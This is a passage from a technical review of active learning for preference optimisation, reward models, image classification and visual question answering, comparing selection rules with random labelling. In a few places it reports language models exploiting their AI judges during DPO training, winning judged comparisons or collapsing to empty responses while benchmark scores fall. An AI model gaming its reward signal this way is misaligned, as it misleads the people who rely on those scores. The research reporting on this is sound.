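The second stage of the rule selects P. Ordinary uncertainty sampling selects S, although the model's estimates already show that S is nearly a tie and its label will be close to a coin flip. Q has the widest range, and *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das et al., 2025) targets this kind of uncertainty. But Q's whole range is above zero, so the model already identifies the better response. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) therefore subtracts the size of the estimated difference from half the width of the range. This gives R the highest score, 0.6, because its range extends well to both sides of zero.

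Muldrew and colleagues had a reason for choosing pairs like P. If the model is confident and wrong, the label corrects a large mistake. DPO multiplies each pair's training gradient by a weight that depends on how wrong the model was. For an estimated reward difference $m$ and a probability $q$ that the model ranks the pair wrongly, the average weight is

$$(1-q)\,\sigma(-m)+q\,\sigma(m)$$

If the model considers a pair a tie, the weight is 0.5 whatever the label. For P, with $m=3$, the weight is 0.95 if the model is wrong and 0.05 if it is right. A calibrated model is wrong about such pairs 5% of the time, so the average weight is 0.09. If the model were wrong 30% of the time, the average would be 0.32. The average exceeds the 0.5 of a tie only if the model is wrong more than half the time.

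The gradient also depends on how much the two responses differ, not only on the weight. Still, the calculation suggests that win rates may have been lower because the rule chooses labels that change the model very little once it ranks most pairs correctly. This could also explain why fewer of the runs that used selection collapsed, since a model that changes less has less opportunity to exploit its judge. If so, a lower learning rate or fewer training steps might prevent as many collapses without the extra computation.

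The study therefore provides little evidence about rules that would choose Q or R, and Oh and colleagues list testing only one selection method among its limitations. They also tested no model above 7B parameters. The results come from the end of training, so we can't tell whether selection helped earlier. The training settings imply about 10,000 labelled pairs per run (625 steps of 64 pairs, with four updates on each pair), which is a lot for a model that needs only a small change in behaviour.

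AI judges could bias the comparison. A reward model always labels the same comparison the same way, while people disagree, and noisy labels usually reduce what active learning can save. People would also probably not prefer an empty response, so human labels might prevent some of the collapses that made random selection look unstable.

### The same rule on smaller models

Muldrew and colleagues found that their rule beat random selection. They trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to continue film reviews positively, and a Pythia model with 805 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and judged the results. The win rates for reviews are against the starting model, and those for Reddit posts are against human-written summaries. Each win rate is an average over nine runs, with 1,024 test prompts per evaluation.

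| Task and labels | Random | Entropy only | Largest reward difference | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews, 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
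| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

On reviews, 512 labels chosen with both stages gave a slightly higher win rate than 768 random ones, so random selection needed at least 1.5 times as many labels to match it. Entropy alone did about as well as random selection on reviews, so most of the benefit came from the second stage.

The methods were equal after the first 128 labels because the model and its reference copy are identical before any training. The implicit reward is therefore zero for every response, which leaves no differences to rank. In later rounds, Muldrew and colleagues found that the model had ranked many of the selected pairs confidently but wrongly, so the rule was working as they intended. Their training procedure may have contributed to these errors. Each round, it returned to the original model and trained for 50 or 70 passes over a few hundred labels, which can make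 a model overconfident.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, tested the same rule on newer models, adding 50 labels per round. It performed well on Gemma-2B, but on Llama-2-7B it did well only in the first round and then fell behind random selection. They explain this much as the calculation above does, saying that early on the model ranks many of the pairs with large reward differences wrongly, but later it already ranks most of them correctly.

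Their own method, ActiveDPO, looks at how a label would change the model. For a prompt $x$ with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, it scores the pair by

$$\big\lVert \nabla r_\theta(x,y_1)-\nabla r_\theta(x,y_2)\big\rVert_{V^{-1}}$$

Here $\nabla r_\theta$ is the gradient of the implicit reward, and $V$ accumulates the gradient differences of the pairs chosen so far. The score is high when a pair would move the model in a direction that earlier labels have not covered. Updating $V$ after each choice also keeps near-duplicates out of the batch. To keep the computation manageable, ActiveDPO computes gradients only for a small set of added weights and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

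In each round, ActiveDPO chose 50 pairs from a pool of 3,000, made by pairing up three responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Three models of 2B to 7B parameters earned higher average rewards on summaries and long answers to questions when trained on the chosen pairs than when trained on randomly selected ones. Lin and colleagues add that selection methods tend to perform more similarly on larger models and on very noisy data.

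Those rewards are weaker evidence than they appear because the reward models that scored the final responses, which were trained on human preferences, also supplied the labels. For the question-answering task, the reward model was the same version of DeBERTa that Oh and colleagues used as their weak judge. They found that a model could win more than 90% of comparisons judged by DeBERTa while losing over 10 points on benchmarks. A method that learns faster from DeBERTa might therefore be learning to exploit it faster. Lin and colleagues report only rewards and win rates, not benchmark scores.

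They also found that the best training data can depend on the model. After they fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different sets of examples, the preference dataset that worked best for one version worked worst for the other. Preference labels chosen for one model may therefore be less useful for training its successor.

### Choosing labels for a reward model

Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, use a classical statistical method called D-optimal design. It chooses data that leave as little uncertainty as possible about the parameters of a model. For a linear reward on fixed features, let $z_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in pair $i$, and $\sigma_i$ the predicted probability that the first response wins. The method seeks the set of pairs $S$ with the largest value of

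$$\det\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)\,z_iz_i^\top\Big)$$

The factor $\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)$ favours uncertain pairs, and the determinant favours pairs whose differences point in varied directions. Kveton and colleagues apply this idea to the last layer of a language model, with extra terms for the DPO reference copy.

Their largest saving comes from a test on image features with simulated preferences that fit the theory. They measured the largest error in the predicted log odds of any preference. One of their two methods, ADPO+, reached the same error with fewer than 8,192 pairs, less than a quarter of the 32,768 that random selection used. But ADPO+ needs every label in the pool before it chooses, so it reduces the amount of training, and a project that still has to buy its labels couldn't use it. The other method, ADPO, chooses pairs before it sees their labels. It was never worse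 than random selection on this measure, and it beat random selection on all three measures at larger budgets.

The results for language models are less clear. Kveton and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 and Phi-3 on pairs from the Nectar dataset, which supplied the correct answers. ADPO was among the best three of five methods at larger budgets, and ADPO+ gave the most confident correct predictions. The trend was least clear for accuracy, probably because many responses were of similar quality.

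The experiment also left little room for selection. The pool had only 5,000 pairs, and the budgets went up to about 4,096. Any two selections of 4,096 pairs must share at least 3,192 of them, so their results can't differ much.

Zhao and Jun provide the strongest evidence in favour of selection, because their main test uses labels from people. They took pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, converted them to frozen features with Gemma 2, and trained only a linear reward model. They added 50 labels per round and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their rule, the one that chooses R above, predicted human preferences on new pairs more accurately than random selection and four other methods. D-optimal design did well early and then improved slowly, while ordinary uncertainty sampling started slowly and almost caught up with their rule.

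Ignoring pairs whose order is already clear can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose there are 100 pairs with unrelated features, and the rewards differ by 1 in 99 of them and by 0.1 in the last. A method that keeps reducing the widest range must spread its labels over all 100 pairs until it has resolved the hardest one, which takes on the order of $100/0.1^2=10{,}000$ labels. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labelling the easy pairs once their order is clear, so it needs on the order of $100+1/0.1^2=200$.

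This comparison assumes that people can label the same pair repeatedly and give independent answers. It also counts all mistakes equally, although ranking two almost equally good responses in the wrong order does little harm.

Zhao and Jun therefore also tested whether the reward model could pick the best of eight responses to a new prompt. Two larger reward models scored the choices. On average, the new rule beat all the others at all three budgets, although some confidence intervals included zero. The reported gain is relative to how much the other method improves on choosing a response at random. If random choice scores 0, the other method 1.0 and the new rule 1.1, the gain is 10%. This can make a small difference look large when the other method's reward model is barely better than random choice.

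This result agrees with other work in which active learning has done better on frozen features. Zhao and Jun leave open whether a language model trained with this reward model would improve by a similar amount.

### Choosing prompts with an existing reward model

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, choose whole prompts instead of pairs. For each prompt, the language model writes five responses, and an existing reward model predicts which response would win in each pair. The score is the variance of these probabilities:

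$$\text{PVar}(x)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(p(y_i\succ y_j\mid x)-\tfrac12\Big)^2$$

The preference variance is zero when every pair is a tie and approaches its maximum of 0.25 when the reward model is nearly certain about every pair. The prompt "Are you an AI assistant?" has low variance because the responses are all much alike, while a request for help hacking a computer has high variance because some responses comply and others refuse. Guo and colleagues proved that a low-variance prompt can produce only a small DPO gradient.

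They then trained models on the highest-variance half of the prompts, a random half, or the lowest-variance half. The table gives win rates in percent on two sets of test prompts for chat models, AlpacaEval 2.0 (adjusted for response length) and Arena-Hard.

| Model and prompts | AlpacaEval, high variance | AlpacaEval, random | Arena-Hard, high variance | Arena-Hard, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
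| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 32.2 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.8 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 19.6 | 17.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 20.4 | 18.0 |

Selecting high-variance prompts outperformed random selection by an average of 1.9 points on AlpacaEval and 1.7 on Arena-Hard. The direction is consistent, though the results include no measure of variation between runs.

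This test saved no human labels, because the reward model that scored the prompts also chose the better and worse responses for training. A reward model that can reliably find pairs in which one response is much better can usually label them too. The result is easier to reconcile with Zhao and Jun's preference for uncertain pairs because a pair with an obvious winner teaches a reward model little about what people want, but can still push a language model strongly towards the better response.

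Guo and colleagues also report that the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance trained a better model than the full dataset. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for the full dataset and 24.2% before training. They describe the labels as human, but GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's ratings. More seriously, they did not train a model on a random 10% for comparison. The model trained on the full dataset performed best after about 64% of the training, so a much smaller random sample might also have come close.

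### Exploration with an uncertain reward model

Some of the largest reported savings come from methods that choose which responses to compare. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model that represents uncertainty by producing many plausible reward functions. For each prompt, their best method draws one of these functions at random and takes the response it scores highest. It then draws other functions until one scores a different response highest, and requests a comparison of the two. The method reached high performance with far fewer labels than passive exploration, which compares responses taken directly from the language model.

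A larger model simulated the human labels, and the measure was the win rate against the original language model. The language model did not train on the labels. It wrote many responses, and the reward model picked one. Selection can help more in this design than in online DPO, because the comparisons concentrate on responses that might be the best available, which the reward model must later tell apart. Knowing which of two random responses is better is less useful, since both may be mediocre.

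*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) applies a similar idea to DPO, choosing prompts by how uncertain their estimated rewards are. The practical version lacks the original method's theoretical guarantee.

### Which differences could explain the disagreement

The results conflict partly because the studies used different selection rules. Oh and colleagues got negative results with a rule that favours confident predictions, while Zhao and Jun, Lin and colleagues and the exploration papers all favour examples the model is uncertain about. But different rules can't explain why favouring confident predictions worked for Muldrew and colleagues and failed two years later.

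Model size does not seem to explain why the rule succeeded in some experiments and failed in others. The other successes involved models with fewer than a billion parameters, but the rule also performed well on Gemma-2B in Lin and colleagues' experiments with DeBERTa reward models. Using the same model and a DeBERTa judge, Oh and colleagues found it 11 points behind random selection on helpfulness and 15 points behind on instruction following. The amount of training may explain the gap, though the tasks also differed. The successes came in experiments that added 50 or 128 labels at a time, and Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768. When they used the largest reward difference alone, their lead on reviews shrank from 6 points at 256 labels to 2 at 768. The rule looks for confident mistakes, so it should work best while there are still many to find.

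Testing this would require training one model with one judge at budgets from about 100 to 10,000 labels, and comparing several selection rules with random selection at each budget. Ideally, people would label the new pairs each rule chose. The language-model experiments here relied on AI judges, simulated preferences or labels that already existed.

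## Experiments that change the starting set, the batch or the pool

Active learning could lose to random selection because the first model has learned too little (a cold start), because each batch is full of near-copies, or because the pool contains examples that the model can't learn however many labels it gets. Researchers have tested these explanations by removing the suspected cause and checking whether active learning then beats random selection. On frozen image features, entropy sampling trailed random selection by much less with a better starting set, and beat it with more varied batches. In visual question answering, active learning beat random selection after researchers removed the questions that models could not learn, but they needed the labels to identify those questions.

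### Starting from cluster centres

Gupte and colleagues experimented on frozen DINOv2 features, adding an average of one label per class in each round. They compared a random first batch with one chosen by k-means clustering, which splits the pool into as many clusters as there are images in the batch. Annotators then label the image nearest the centre of each cluster.

On CIFAR-100, starting from cluster centres rather than random examples raised first-round accuracy from 48.0% to 72.4%. Missing classes probably explain much of the difference, because 100 random labels cover only about 63 of the 100 classes on average, and the classifier can't predict a class that has no labelled examples. When all later labels were random, the benefit fell from 24.4 points in the first round to 3.7 at 400 labels and 0.4 at 800. This fits the explanation, since 400 random labels cover about 98 classes.

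The next table gives accuracy in percent at four labels per class. The random-start figures come from subtracting the gains that Gupte and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Random start, random selection | Random start, entropy | Cluster start, random selection | Cluster start, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 78.8 | 70.4 | 82.5 | 78.8 |
| Food-101 | 77.2 | 58.6 | 79.3 | 72.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | 86.8 | 68.6 | 88.8 | 85.6 |
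| DomainNet-Real | 73.1 | 58.7 | 76.0 | 72.2 |

The better start cut entropy sampling's average deficit against random selection from about 15 points to about 4.5, so a cold start explains much of the early failure. But entropy sampling was still behind on all four datasets, and it remained behind at 16 labels per class.

Some earlier studies found that the starting set made no difference. Margatina and Aletras cite one on text, and Gupte and colleagues discuss one on images. The image study started with about as many labels as Gupte and colleagues finished with, so its result is compatible with theirs. The starting set matters when there are only a few labels per class.

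### Choosing the first texts by surprise

Pretrained language models offer another way around the cold start, because they can judge a text before they have any labels for the task. Yuan, Lin and Boyd-Graber (2020), in *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling*, introduced a method called ALPS (active learning by processing surprisal). It uses BERT's ability to predict words from their context:

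1. For a random 15% of the words in each sentence, ALPS computes the surprisal $-\log p(w\mid x)$, where $p(w\mid x)$ is the probability BERT gives to word $w$ in sentence $x$. A word with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.7, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9.
2. It puts these values in a vector with one entry for each position in the sentence, fills the other entries with zeros, and scales the vector to length one.
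3. It clusters the vectors, and annotators label the sentence nearest each centre.

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models on news articles, medical abstracts and two sets of film reviews, adding 100 labels per round up to 1,000. On the news and reviews, ALPS had the highest accuracy in the early rounds. On the medical abstracts, it did about as well as BADGE. Entropy sampling did worst there, which Yuan and colleagues attributed to the cold start. The differences between methods shrank as labels accumulated.

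ALPS does not use the classifier to choose examples, so it can choose all 1,000 at once. Choosing them at once gave the same accuracy as choosing them in ten rounds, 82% on one set of film reviews and 84% on the medical abstracts. A project that can hire annotators only once could therefore use ALPS.

It isn't clear why the method works. Each entry in the surprisal vector stands for a position in the sentence, so two sentences are close when their surprising words fall in the same places, whatever the sentences mean. Still, clustering BERT's own sentence features worked less well. On film reviews, those features scored 0.04 for cluster separation, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.38 for the surprisal vectors. Poor separation may be one reason why clustering frozen features has been more successful with DINOv2 than with BERT.

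### Batches full of near-copies

Uncertainty sampling scores each example separately, and a linear classifier gives similar scores to images with similar features. Suppose a classifier can't tell maples from oaks, and the pool contains 500 pictures of each. The 100 most uncertain images could then be almost all maples and oaks. The first dozen labels might be enough for the classifier to learn the difference, but the rest of the batch would add little, and the other classes would get few labels until the next round.

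Gupte and colleagues tested a simple fix. They selected the most uncertain images, 50 times as many as the batch would hold. For CIFAR-100, they grouped these 5,000 candidates into 100 clusters and labelled the image nearest each centre. They also applied dropout when the classifier made its predictions, setting a random share of the features to zero, which adds some randomness to the ranking. Every run in this comparison began with a random batch, so a better starting set can't explain the results.

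| Dataset | Random, 4 per class | Clustered entropy, 4 per class | Random, 16 per class | Entropy, 16 per class | Clustered entropy, 16 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 78.8 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 91.4 |
| Food-101 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 87.5 | 82.7 | 88.7 |
| ImageNet-100 | 86.8 | 90.4 | 93.3 | 89.7 | 94.2 |
| DomainNet-Real | 73.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 79.0 | 84.5 |

On CIFAR-100 at four labels per class, the fix raised entropy sampling from 70.4% to 86.7%, compared with 78.8% for random selection. Across the four datasets, it turned an average deficit of 15 points against random selection into an average lead of 5. Most of the gain came from clustering. Dropout added 4.8 points on CIFAR-100 at two labels per class, but only 0.4 at four.

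By 16 labels per class, the lead over random selection was about two points on CIFAR-100 and smaller on two of the other datasets. The saving in labels held up better than the lead in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, clustered entropy reached 89.8% with eight labels per class, while random selection reached 89.2% with 16, so clustered entropy still needed fewer than half as many labels to match random selection.

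Once clustering made the batches more diverse, the choice of uncertainty score mattered little. At four labels per class on CIFAR-100, results for least confidence, entropy, margin and BALD ranged from 70.4% to 82.6% without clustering and from 86.6% to 87.1% with it. Much of the difference between these scores may therefore come from how repetitive their batches are.

The candidates were 5,000 of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images, so the clustering had many to choose from. TypiClust, which ignores uncertainty, scored 86.4% at four labels per class from the same random start, so restricting the choice to uncertain images added almost nothing there. At 16 labels per class, the restriction added 1.4 points.

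### DropQuery

Gupte and colleagues combined these findings in a method called DropQuery:

1. Cluster the pool and label the image nearest each centre.
2. Train the linear classifier on the labels so far.
3. Make three copies of each unlabelled image's feature vector, and set each feature in each copy to zero with a probability of 75%.
4. Keep the image as a candidate if the classifier's prediction changes on at least two of the three copies. This happens most often near a boundary between classes.
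5. Group the candidates into as many clusters as the batch has places, label the image nearest each centre, and return to step 2.

On CIFAR-100, DropQuery scored 87.7% at four labels per class and 91.5% at 16, about the same as clustered entropy. Replacing its first batch with a random one lowered its score by 2.5 points at two labels per class but only 0.3 at four, so varied batches soon made up for a poor start.

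Gupte and colleagues also tested DropQuery on larger and more specialised collections of photographs. Across eight natural-image datasets, it was significantly more accurate than random selection in about 91% of rounds. On four sets of biomedical images it was competitive, but its advantage over other methods was less consistent.

Adding semi-supervised learning helped only early on. Gupte and colleagues tried label propagation, which copies labels to similar unlabelled images. With a random first batch, it raised DropQuery's first-round accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 48.1% to 53.3%. But at 16 labels per class on DomainNet-Real, it lowered DropQuery's accuracy from 84.8% to 82.1%, the same as random selection without label propagation. DropQuery chooses images near class boundaries, where a copied label is most likely to be wrong. Other semi-supervised methods might do better, but many retrain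 the image model and so can't be used with frozen features.

### Is there a switch from typical to uncertain examples?

On DINOv2 features, Gupte and colleagues report no sign of the switch that Hacohen and colleagues predicted, in which the best examples to label change from typical to uncertain as labels accumulate. On CIFAR-100 and DomainNet-Real, clustered uncertainty sampling was about level with TypiClust at two labels per class and ahead of it by the time each class had 16 labels.

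Their results on the other two datasets look more like a switch in which method is better. On Food-101, TypiClust led clustered margin sampling by 4.7 points at two labels per class and by 0.8 at four, then trailed by 0.3 at eight and by 1.6 at 16. ImageNet-100 showed the same pattern with smaller gaps.

Clustering also makes this a weak test of the prediction, because the image nearest the centre of a cluster is typical of that cluster. The experiment shows that uncertainty can help early on when the batch is also varied, but plain entropy sampling, which uses uncertainty alone, still did worse than random selection at 16 labels per class on all four datasets.

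All four datasets have classes of roughly equal size, as Gupte and colleagues acknowledge. If some classes were rare, the first clusters might miss some of them.

### Questions that models could not learn

Varied batches don't help if the uncertain examples are impossible to learn. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found this problem in visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture. They tested eight methods and five models on four datasets. The two largest were VQA-2, with about 400,000 questions written by people, and GQA, with about 900,000 generated automatically. The other two were small subsets of VQA-2 about sports and food, with 20 possible answers each.

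No method consistently beat random selection, and some did worse. The best result was a slight gain for least confidence with one model on the sports questions. The methods did no better with LXMERT, which was pretrained on pictures paired with text, and on the sports questions they all did worse than random selection with that model.

Karamcheti and colleagues tested the usual explanations for active learning's small gains. They varied the starting set from 5% to 50% of the pool, or up to 200,000 labels on VQA-2, so a cold start can't be the whole cause. They also used dropout to get better uncertainty estimates and core-set to get more varied batches. Their test of whether repetition within batches was a cause was weaker than the others, because core-set often does badly for reasons unrelated to repetition, and they did not cluster the uncertain questions the way Gupte and colleagues later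 clustered images.

Starting with half of VQA-2 also left little to gain. Adding the other 200,000 labels raised accuracy by only two percentage points, which suggested that training on many of the questions helped very little.

### Mapping what a model learns

To find those questions, Karamcheti and colleagues used an existing technique called dataset maps. They trained a model on the whole pool and, after each pass through the data, recorded the probability it gave to each question's correct answer. A question's confidence is the average of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation. The table shows four invented questions.

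| Question | Probability of the correct answer after passes 1 to 4 | Confidence | Variability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the bus? | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Is the man running? | 0.70, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| What is the child holding? | 0.10, 0.30, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| What does the sign say? | 0.04, 0.06, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.0004 |

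The model learns the question about the child during training but makes no progress on the question about the sign. In VQA-2 and the other datasets, 25–30% of the questions were like the one about the sign, with low confidence and low variability.

Labelling errors were too rare to explain so many hard questions. Karamcheti and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen hard questions from each of VQA-2 and GQA, and all of them fell into a few groups. In VQA-2, the questions required the model to read text in the picture or to know facts that the picture didn't show, such as the meaning of a symbol. In GQA, some questions had several correct answers, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds many objects, and others required several steps of reasoning. These groups are collective outliers, because their members resemble each other but differ from the rest of the data.

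Uncertainty sampling chose these questions because the models' predictions were uncertain, BALD chose them because the sampled models' predictions differed, and core-set chose them because they looked unlike the questions already labelled. Least confidence and BALD chose many unlearnable questions early and moved to easier ones only as the unlearnable ones ran out.

If 30% of the questions in a pool are unlearnable, 100 random labels include about 70 useful ones. A method that uses 60 of its 100 labels on unlearnable questions gets only 40 useful ones. To match random selection, those 40 must improve the model, on average, 1.75 times as much as a useful random label does.

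### Removing the unlearnable questions

Karamcheti and colleagues then removed the questions with the lowest product of confidence and variability and repeated the experiments. With half the pool removed, active learning needed a third to a half as many labels as random selection. The saving was smaller when they removed 25% of the pool, and smaller still at 10%. This pattern is good evidence that the removed questions caused the failure.

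The 50% experiment removed more than the unlearnable questions. Those made up at most about 30% of the pool, so at least two-fifths of the removed questions must have been learnable. Some of these were probably very easy, because a question that the model answers correctly from the start, like the one about the bus, also has a low product. Removing easy questions should help random selection, which would otherwise waste labels on them, so their removal probably doesn't explain why active learning did better.

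A real project can't use this filter, because computing confidence requires the correct answer to every question in the pool, and those answers are the labels the project is trying to collect. The experiment is useful as a diagnosis. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to recognise unlearnable examples from the labels collected so far, but they did not test it.

### Unlearnable examples in language inference

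In *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023), Snijders, Kiela and Margatina repeated the removal experiment on text. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The pool contained 20,000 examples from each of the datasets SNLI, ANLI and WANLI. Snijders and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, starting with 500 labels and ending with 4,000, and ran each experiment five times. They also tested the models on the MNLI dataset, which was not in the pool.

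The table shows the lead over random selection in percentage points, before and after removing the 25% of the pool with the lowest product of confidence and variability. Entropy sampling here averages the predictions from several dropout runs.

| Test set | Entropy, full pool | Entropy, filtered pool | BALD, full pool | BALD, filtered pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
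| ANLI | +0.5 | +0.8 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| WANLI | −0.9 | −0.3 | −1.3 | +0.7 |
| MNLI | +1.2 | +3.6 | −0.1 | +1.6 |

Both methods gained an average of about 1.1 points relative to random selection. Snijders and colleagues conclude that uncertainty-based methods recover once the outliers are removed. The direction of the change supports this, but the effect is much smaller than in visual question answering. Nearly half of the total improvement came from MNLI, where results also varied most between runs, with standard deviations of up to 2.6 points. A third method, which selects examples unlike the labelled ones, went from slightly better than random selection to slightly worse.

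Snijders and colleagues also trained models on 4,000 examples of known difficulty. Models trained on only the two hardest groups scored 34% on SNLI and 33% on MNLI, no better than guessing among three answers. Those trained on easy and medium examples scored 86% and 76%. But on ANLI, the hardest test set, models trained on medium and hard examples did best, scoring 39.1% compared with 36.9% for easy and medium ones. A filter that removed every hard example would therefore also remove some that help on difficult tests.

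Many of the hardest examples in SNLI and WANLI had wrong labels or no clear answer. One SNLI example describes a man sitting in a beached canoe by a lake, but it is labeled as not implying that he is sitting outside. In ANLI, more of the hardest examples had correct labels but needed difficult reasoning, such as working out someone's age from a date of birth.

Entropy and BALD also selected examples in a different order than in visual question answering. They first chose mostly easy examples and moved to harder ones as labels accumulated. Snijders and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few labels estimates its uncertainty too poorly to find the difficult examples. If so, starting with few labels makes the model somewhat less likely to select outliers at first. This would also explain why Karamcheti and colleagues saw the opposite order, since their models usually started with 10%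 of the pool labeled, which is 40,000 examples on VQA-2.

### Do stronger models have fewer unlearnable examples?

Reading text in images was one of the main obstacles for the models of 2021, but current models do it well. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that correctly handled 284 of 300 text-recognition examples in the OCRBench benchmark. In *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), two strong vision-language models gave slightly worse answers when they were given a separate transcript of the text in each picture. This is probably because they could already read most of the text and the transcript added errors.

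Vision-language models can probably now learn to answer a question about the first word on a car, but they still don't read perfectly. *ReViCo* (2026) found that people were still considerably better than these models at finding and correcting mistakes in text shown in images.

Other examples remain unlearnable in current forms of training. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train models on maths problems with answers that a program can check. They studied the problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. The model never solved some of these during training. Of the rest, roughly half stayed below 10% even though the model was sometimes rewarded for a correct answer. Neither giving the model more correct solutions nor adding similar problems written by GPT-5 closed the gap with the problems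 it did learn.

The gradients from these problems had little in common with those from the rest of the data, so progress on the rest did not carry over to them. This could hurt selection methods such as BADGE and ActiveDPO, which look for gradients that point in new directions and so might favour problems like these. Chen and colleagues did not test active learning, and their models had only 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They found that hard problems had more typical gradients in models with an extra 20 billion tokens of pretraining. Better pretraining may therefore make some of these problems learnable, but they measured only the gradients, not whether the models then learned the problems.

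More capable models won't help with questions that have several correct answers, or with wrong labels. As models improve, such examples could make up a larger share of what active learning selects. Suppose a model is uncertain about 40% of a pool, of which 30 percentage points are learnable and 10 are ambiguous. Labeling a quarter of the uncertain examples is then wasted effort. If a stronger model is uncertain about only 5 points of the learnable part, two-thirds of its uncertain examples are ambiguous. The number of unlearnable examples may have fallen a lot since 2021, while uncertainty sampling still selects those that remain. Nobody appears to have repeated the removal experiment with a current model, so the net effect is unknown.

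Ambiguous questions still seem to be poor training data. In *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned recent vision-language models on VQAv2 (the same dataset as VQA-2), for which ten annotators had answered each question and said how sure they were. Training on questions whose annotators were unsure gave the worst results, and adding those questions to the rest made the models worse. The effect was clear on their own measure, which gives less credit for answers that annotators doubted. The differences in standard accuracy were marginal, so these labels may be closer to useless than to harmful.

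Lan and colleagues also built a filter that doesn't need a label for every example. They collect answers and confidence ratings for a random 5% of the data and fine-tune a model on them. The labelled questions whose annotators were fairly confident provide a reference for the answer probabilities that a good question should produce. The filter discards an unlabelled question if the model's probabilities for it are too far from that reference. Replacing the filter with random selection lowered the final score by 3.6 to 4.5 points on their own measure, across two models and two datasets. However, the model itself labelled the questions that passed, so the result shows that the filter can find questions a model can safely label. Whether it would also find the questions most worth sending to people is untested.

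## Experiments that test whether selection scores predict a label's value

Ranking a pool by a selection score saves labels only if the top-ranked examples improve the model more than the rest. In tests on pretrained language models, the usual scores have predicted this poorly. Disagreement between reward models was only weakly related to their errors, and no common score predicted how well a translation model would do after training. Better uncertainty estimates have not reliably fixed the problem, although in one large simulated experiment, a better ensemble reportedly needed far fewer labels.

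### Choosing summary comparisons

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built an ensemble, or set of models, from several copies of one pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. They gave each copy a new final layer, with random starting weights, to output a reward. They then fine-tuned the whole copy on its own random half of a set of people's judgements of which of two summaries was better.

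The pool contained 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, all with existing human labels. For each new label, the procedure drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one with the highest score, up to a total of 4,096. Gleave and Irving compared three scores with random selection:

- Uncertainty sampling took the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50%.
- Variance selection took the comparison on which the members' probabilities differed most, as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.
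- Thompson sampling drew one member of the ensemble at random and took the item to which that member gave the highest reward.

Over five runs with different random seeds, none of the three was significantly more accurate than random selection. The result was the same at 1,024 labels and when the test used summaries of news articles.

The task left little room for improvement. A model of this size trained on the full dataset agreed with people on only about 62% of the test comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Five runs could easily miss an advantage of about one percentage point.

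### Checking disagreement against a known answer

This result could be due to bad uncertainty estimates, a bad rule for using them, or a pool in which all comparisons are about equally useful. To test the estimates alone, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full human dataset and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They drew artificial labels from this "oracle", trained an ensemble on some of them, and measured how far the ensemble's predicted probability was from the oracle's on each comparison. Then they checked whether its members' predictions differed most on the comparisons where the ensemble's error was largest.

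The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 for an ensemble of three models and 0.36 for an ensemble of 42. (A value of 1 would mean that disagreement and error ranked the comparisons in the same order, and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated.) Even the best ensemble's disagreement therefore explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving conclude that poor estimates largely explain why selection failed.

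With a correlation of 0.36, variance selection should still have helped somewhat. If disagreement and error both follow a bell curve, the comparison with the most disagreement out of 16 has an error about 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.8 if the error could be estimated perfectly. Either the benefit was too small to detect in five runs, or the comparisons with large errors were not the ones that improved the model most.

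### Why good calibration is not enough

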